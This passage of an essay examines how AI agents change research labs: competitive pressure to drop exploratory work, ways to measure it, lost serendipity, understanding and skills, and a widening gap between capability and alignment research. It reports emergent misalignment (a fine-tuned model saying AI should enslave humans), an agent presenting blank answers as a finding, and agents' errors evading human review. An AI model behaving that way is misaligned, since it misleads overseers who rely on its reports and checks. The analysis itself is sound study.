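Suppose one lab drops its exploratory research and improves its models 10% faster each year than a rival that keeps it. The rival has a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough that makes its models three times better. In the long run, keeping the research is slightly better, since the breakthroughs are worth about 11.6% a year in compound growth. But there is a 73% chance that the rival has found nothing after three years (0.9³), and its models are then about a quarter worse. After ten years, there is a 65% chance that the rival is ahead. The numbers are invented, but they show that competition can favor dropping exploratory research for long enough to shut it down, even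 when keeping it would be better in the long run.

Having more rivals helps if they do different things. If five labs keep the research and work independently, each with a 10% chance of a breakthrough per year, there is a 79% chance that at least one has a breakthrough within three years (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If all five drop it, the chance is zero, and no lab falls behind the others. Real labs are somewhere in between. They hire from one another, report many of the same benchmarks, and use agents with similar strengths, so they are likely to find the same kinds of work inconvenient.

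Copying weakens the penalty further. Several labs adopted Muon after others had developed it, with far less effort than inventing it took. A lab that expects to be able to copy breakthroughs loses little by leaving the search to others, and each of the others can reason the same way. Secrecy may help by making copying harder, since a lab has more reason to look for discoveries it can keep to itself.

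Competition also works only as well as the measures that customers use. Law schools competed intensely, which gave them more reason to chase the ranking, because a school that ignored it risked losing applicants to one that didn't. Buyers of AI models have more direct evidence, since they can try a model on their own work in an afternoon. But they can't compare current models with one that would have come from research nobody did.

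Mistakes in finished work are much easier to notice than a mistaken decision to quietly abandon a research direction, which leaves no manuscript to withdraw. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others the day after it released its mathematical results.

### Telling the three outcomes apart

Recasting, dropping and remeasuring can all produce the same success rate, so a lab needs other evidence to tell them apart. Three observations would do this fairly well.

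| Observation | Recasting | Dropping | Remeasuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old agent's success on the lab's new tasks, with every task counted | Rises | Rises | Stays the same |
| Questions that were open before the change | Lab still answers them | Lab abandons many | Lab still answers them |
| People's hours on work that resists splitting | Fall | Fall | Stay the same |

A lab could draw a random sample of all its research tasks, including those nobody gave to an agent, and keep it fixed. Running each new agent on this sample would show whether agents are getting better. Running an old agent on a fresh sample would show whether the tasks are getting easier for agents. If an agent from March succeeded at 44% of March's tasks and 68% of October's, the tasks must have changed, because with 200 tasks in each sample, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about ten points.

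In practice, old tasks become less useful as the lab's code changes, and a new model may have seen their solutions in its training data. People would also have to judge the tasks that have no automatic check. If the lab left those out to save money, it would repeat the mistake that the sample is supposed to detect.

Tracking open questions takes less work. Before reorganizing, a lab could list the questions its researchers consider important, with a sentence on what would count as an answer to each. A year later, people who had no part in the reorganization could record whether the lab had answered each question, was still working on it or had dropped it. Some questions deserve to be dropped, so the lab would also need to know how many it dropped in a normal year before the reorganization.

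Records of how people spend their time would help interpret the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track this, and OpenAI's November report has a section on how its researchers allocate their time. If researchers spend less time on open-ended work and the lab still answers the kinds of questions it used to, it has probably found a better way to do the work. If the lab also answers fewer of those questions, it has probably given the work up. If agents take over the tasks that can be split up while people move to the difficult ones, as OpenAI expects, the lab has divided its labor without changing what research requires.

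The most direct test is to run the same project both ways. A lab could pair similar questions and randomly assign one of each pair to a team that works in checked units and the other to a team that organizes itself as it likes. Both teams would have the same agents, computing power and deadline. Chan and colleagues propose randomized comparisons of people and AI, and warn that these take much more effort than benchmarks or surveys. This test differs slightly, since both teams would use AI and only the organization of the work would vary.

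The shadow evaluations come close to this design, because agents took on questions that human researchers had already spent months answering. But they compared agents with people, not different ways of organizing work. Kirgis and colleagues could also study only two papers, because each needed days of an expert's time. They note that such judgments can be unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

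With judgments this noisy, a lab would need about 31 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference half as large as the typical variation between pairs. That many pairs is affordable for questions that take a week, at least for a company that spends thousands of dollars a day on some researchers' agents. It is not affordable for full training runs, so the test would have to use smaller models and would miss problems that appear only at scale.

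Even 31 pairs could miss the most important loss. If working in units usually does just as well but misses the one project in twenty that would have led to something big, there is a 20% chance (0.95³¹) that the sample contains no such project. If it contains one, that project will look like an outlier. The lab would therefore also have to make room for work it had excluded, as Merton's unions did when they admitted the workers they had excluded. For example, it could give a few researchers several years of protected time and computing power for questions that fit no unit.

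## What would be lost?

Even if a lab gave every researcher an agent and changed nothing else, people would practice some skills less and ask one another for help less often. Redesigning its workflows would add other losses, because the lab would divide work that one person used to see whole and judge each piece by a score chosen in advance. The lab can reduce those added losses without giving up its agents.

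### A narrower range of questions

The best evidence on breadth comes from the natural sciences, where AI tools spread long before agents did. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six fields, from biology to geology. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI and found about 311,000 (0.75%). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first research project 1.37 years sooner.

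To measure breadth, the researchers used another model to place every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They compared how much of this space was covered by samples of papers that used AI and samples of papers that didn't. The AI papers covered 4.63% less, and they covered less in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on topics close to the same popular result without building on each other's work.

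These figures compare AI papers with other papers. AI papers were under 1% of the total, so science as a whole can't have narrowed by anywhere near 4.63%. It may not have narrowed at all if the AI papers added to other research instead of replacing it. The research that grew out of a single AI paper was slightly broader than usual. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused the differences, and they left out computer science, the field closest to the work of an AI lab.

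They also found that scientists' adoption of AI in a topic was related to how much data was available, and had almost nothing to do with the topic's earlier impact or funding. Scientists took AI to the questions that suited it without anyone redesigning research. A lab that prefers questions whose answers are easy to check automatically would be adding another reason to choose a question for its convenience.

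On the other hand, agents let people do things they couldn't try before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft, in which 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach and 45% described doing familiar work faster. This is good evidence that individuals broaden what they do, but it doesn't show whether the group's work becomes more varied, because everyone could branch out in the same direction.

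Running more trials should still help. Suppose a problem has 100 possible approaches, and a lab's 20 researchers would each have tried a different one. With agents, the lab can make 1,000 attempts. Even if the agents spend 900 of these on the same ten favorites and scatter the rest at random, they will try about 70 of the 100 approaches. But the other 90 approaches get only about one attempt each on average, so one that needs a lot of adjustment before it beats the baseline would look like a failure. A lab that wants to explore broadly would have to reserve several attempts for each neglected approach, including some that have already scored badly.

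### Findings nobody was looking for

Some results in AI research came from people who were trying to do something else. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI published *Grokking*, about small models that learn arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. On one division problem, a model memorized its training examples within 1,000 training steps but showed almost no sign of having learned the general rule until about 100,000. It needed nearly a million to get almost every new example right. *MIT Technology Review* later reported that two of the researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, had found the effect after accidentally leaving experiments running for days instead of hours.

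Jan Betley and colleagues described another surprise in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The team had been studying whether models can describe habits they acquired in training, and did not expect this effect.

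An agent with a fixed score would probably have missed both findings. In the arithmetic experiment, the score was suitable, since accuracy on new examples is what eventually rose. But a limit of 10,000 steps, ten times what the model needed to memorize its examples, would have ended the run before that happened. With the insecure code, more time would not have helped, because an agent scored on how often the model wrote unsafe code would have had no reason to ask it about the future of humanity.

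A lab could guard against some of this by letting a few runs continue far beyond their limit. But if one run in a hundred went on for 1,000 times its normal length, total computation would rise about elevenfold, which is feasible for tiny models but not for large ones. The lab could also ask every newly trained model a broad set of unrelated questions, which takes much less computation. This would now catch the effect that Betley's team found, but people know to include those questions because of that discovery.

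Agents might also find more surprises than people do, because they run more experiments and can read every log. But someone would have to sort the discoveries from the mistakes, such as the blank answers that GPT-6 Astra presented as a finding in Epoch AI's pilot experiment.

Nobody knows how many surprises busy human researchers ignore, so it is hard to say how much worse agents would be. But the loss comes mostly from the redesign. A researcher who uses an agent informally can still notice an odd result and spend an afternoon on it, while a unit with a deadline and a single score leaves no room for that.

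### Seeing how the parts fit

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) is about makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, that lost their market even though they understood every component of their product. In the period the paper covers, 1962 to 1986, the industry went through several generations of aligner, most of which used familiar components in a new arrangement. The leaders in one generation usually invested in the next and did badly at it.

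Kasper Instruments made contact aligners, which press a stencil of the circuit against the wafer. Canon then succeeded with a proximity aligner, which holds the stencil a tiny distance away. The parts looked much the same, but the machine had to control the gap precisely, which changed what the other parts had to do. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own. When customers complained that Kasper's proximity aligner was inaccurate, the company blamed their procedures. Kasper left the business in 1981.

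Henderson and Clark argue that once a design has settled, companies organize around it. Engineers specialize in components and stop discussing how the components fit together, because that no longer changes. The company's knowledge of how they fit together remains in who talks to whom and in what information engineers have learned to ignore. These habits save time as long as the arrangement of the components stays the same.

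Automatic checks could have the same effect in an AI lab. A check on an optimizer, for example, relies on assumptions about the rest of the model that were true when someone wrote the check. If the model's design changes, agents may keep passing the check while the optimizer causes problems elsewhere in the model, as Muon did with the attention logits.

Testing everything together is necessary, and a lab does this when it trains the whole model in the end. That can reveal a problem, but somebody still has to be able to work out what went wrong. Kasper had a whole machine, saw it fail and misread the failure.

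A better reply is that agents have no careers invested in a component. Kasper could not replace its engineers' habits overnight, but a lab can start a new agent with a different brief, or give one agent the whole codebase and ask it to look for outdated assumptions. It is less clear whether agents are good enough at finding such assumptions. One Anthropic employee thought people's advantage over the models was still in "seeing the bigger picture". If so, a lab that turns its researchers into reviewers of small pieces would give up what they do best. That loss would come from the redesign rather than from using agents, since researchers could instead spend the time they save learning more about the whole system.

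### Answers without understanding

Mathematicians have argued about this more openly than AI researchers, because agents began solving famous mathematical problems in 2026. In September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for mathematicians' real goal of understanding the ideas involved. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it took new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and teaching. The medalists warn that a rush of solutions without that work could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

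Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes the steps that turn an open problem into useful knowledge. Someone has to find a proof, verify it, explain it clearly and get other mathematicians to absorb it. Eventually the result becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. AI speeds up finding and verifying proofs the most, so unread proofs pile up. Tao thinks the last step, becoming part of the standard theory, is the most valuable, and that many applications become possible only after it. It is also the hardest to speed up, because it depends on broad agreement among people.

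Better writing by AI would help, but Tao points out that a proof can be too polished. When people write proofs, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows where the argument was difficult. A text that presents every step as equally easy is hard to learn from, even though it is pleasant to read.

Tao's *Math 2.0* (2026), a set of slides from October, suggests that AI labs put mathematical problems first because computers can check proofs, the work needs no physical experiments, and there is plenty of good data. Applications that lacked one of these advantages got lower priority. The labs chose the mathematical problems because the answers could be checked, and they might choose their own research questions for the same reason.

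In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects a community of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. This is a fair point about individuals, but it assumes that enough people will do the interpreting. The medalists worry that results will arrive faster than people can interpret them.

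The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people can't separate useful answers from the understanding behind them, because without that understanding they don't know what to ask. This argument also applies to AI labs, which might object that they sell models, not understanding, and already use plenty of methods that nobody can fully explain.

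Moonshot's researchers, for example, fixed the uneven updates in Muon by working out that an update's size depended on the shape of the matrix. This let them correct the updates for matrices of any shape. An agent might have scored just as well on one model by finding a good setting through trial and error, but whoever trained the next model would have had to start again, because nobody would have known why the setting worked.

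Researchers can lose track of their own work too. An employee quoted by Anthropic describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Heavy use of agents can cause this even if the workflow hasn't been redesigned, but judging work only by a score makes it worse, because nobody gets credit for explaining why something worked.

Dividing the work does not necessarily cause the loss. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes Tao's enthusiasm for splitting a problem into small chunks, solving them separately and reassembling them, with a program to confirm that every piece is correct. This lets strangers work together without trusting one another's proofs. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in a single interview in November, Tao said AI companies treat proofs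 as an unwanted by-product of training, but also called for a new era of "Big Math" in which large teams of people and AI work together.

The two positions are consistent, because Tao objects to stopping once a program has accepted the answer, and the large projects Tao hopes for would have people who want to understand the result. Tao's proposed rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. A lab could apply the same rule before it merges an important change into its training recipe. This would be too slow for every small fix, but a lab changes its main recipe far less often than its code.

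### Skill, and asking a colleague

Supervising agents requires some of the skills that agents replace. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI help affects learning. In the study, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. A random half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

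According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, which people have to do when they review an agent's work. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

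| How people used the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Handed over the whole task | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Handed over more and more as they went on | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on the assistant to find and fix errors | 31 min | 24% |

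Each row averages only about four people, and they chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the kind of people who ask good questions anyway. Still, the table suggests that people can learn while using AI. The people who learned most took about four and a half minutes longer than those who handed over everything. A lab that measures finished tasks would push people toward handing over everything, because it is faster.

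The experiment used GPT-4o, now a very old model, in a chat window, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. Today's agents leave a beginner with much less to do, so the effect on learning could be larger. It could also matter less if agents become so reliable that few people need to know a library like Trio. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, found that they are learning fewer programming languages, or learning them less deeply, but getting better at designing software and directing agents. That may be a good trade for an AI lab, as long as someone can still find the errors that agents can't.

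Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found differences in how cohorts of competitive programmers practice that are consistent with AI use, but could not show that AI caused them.

Agents also replace conversations. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 junior developers interviewed said they no longer needed to ask how to implement something or which library to use, though they still asked senior colleagues about the project's conventions and architecture. This arguably makes better use of the seniors' time, since they now get the questions that only they can answer, but small questions also teach people who knows what. An Anthropic employee said work had run on "a gift economy of small favors", each of which made two people a little more aware of each other. The employee called each request to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration",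 even though Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favor.

This is one person's remark, and nobody has measured how much the favors mattered. They may have helped research as well as morale. Helping a colleague with a broken script is one way to learn what a neighboring team is doing, and partial mirroring depends on that wider knowledge.

Beginners may have fewer colleagues to ask. Hao and colleagues found that teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior scientists and 11% fewer established ones than other teams. The juniors who used AI were more likely to go on to lead research projects, so AI seems to have helped those who joined these teams. The study can't show whether AI replaced other junior scientists or whether small teams were more likely to adopt it.

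These losses would happen with or without a redesign, but the redesign affects how large they are. A small task with a clear goal and an automatic check is good work for an agent and good practice for a beginner. Shen and Tamkin's Trio exercises were tasks of this kind. If a lab gives all such tasks to agents, new researchers will have to start with the hard, vague ones. The lab could instead set some aside for people to do by hand, which would slow work slightly.

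### Alignment and capability research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, while capability research tries to make them better at tasks. If agents first speed up work that can be scored, capability research may gain more than alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain why in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again, but alignment researchers can't put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something important to see whether it does harm. They have to use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.

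Amdahl's law gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose agents can do 60% of capability research and 40% of alignment research, and do that part 50 times faster. Capability research then goes 2.4 times as fast as it did before agents were used, and alignment research 1.6 times, so capability research has sped up about 1.5 times as much. If the lab then redesigns its work so that agents can do 80% of capability research, but finds no way to do the same for alignment, capability research goes 4.6 times as fast as it did before agents, which is about 2.8 times the speedup in alignment research. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a redesign could widen a gap that agents had already opened.

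In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He distinguishes empirical work, such as running experiments on models, from conceptual work, such as arguments about the behavior of much more capable systems. Experiments give better feedback, so empirical work should be easier to evaluate and automate. Progress on it could help with conceptual work, for example by giving people better ways to check what agents tell them. If Carlsmith is right, the gap is largest in conceptual work and may shrink with time.

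There is some evidence for this. Anthropic's weak-to-strong project turned an alignment problem into a score that agents could raise. Alignment experiments also need code, data and training runs, which agents handle as well in alignment as in other research. And capability research involves decisions that no program can score, such as which large project to fund. But the weak-to-strong method made no significant difference on a production model, so people still had to check whether a higher score meant a real improvement.

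Bowkis and colleagues worry more that alignment research will be wrong without anyone noticing than that it will be slow. In most fields, a mistake shows up when the next experiment fails, but a lab might learn of a mistake in alignment research only after releasing a dangerous model. Agents could make such mistakes harder to spot. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people overlook.

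Combining results is a problem even when each one is sound. Suppose five safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. But if there is a 2% chance that a shared mistake makes all of them miss it, all five will miss it at least 2% of the time, about 2,000 times as often. Each test can still have the same 10% error rate, so checking the tests one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Human researchers share some assumptions, but agents running on the same model also share the same training, so they are likely to share mistakes. If the safety work were divided among them, their results could look like independent evidence when they aren't.

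A lab can offset a difference in speed between capability and alignment research by moving people and computing power to alignment, as OpenAI partly did in 2026. In the example above, the lab would need 2.8 times as much alignment labor to restore the original balance, if progress rose in proportion to labor. That might be roughly true for experiments that can run side by side, but it is much less likely for theoretical work with one central obstacle, where extra researchers and agents would mostly wait for the same idea. In that case, the lab would have to slow its capability research to keep the two in balance.
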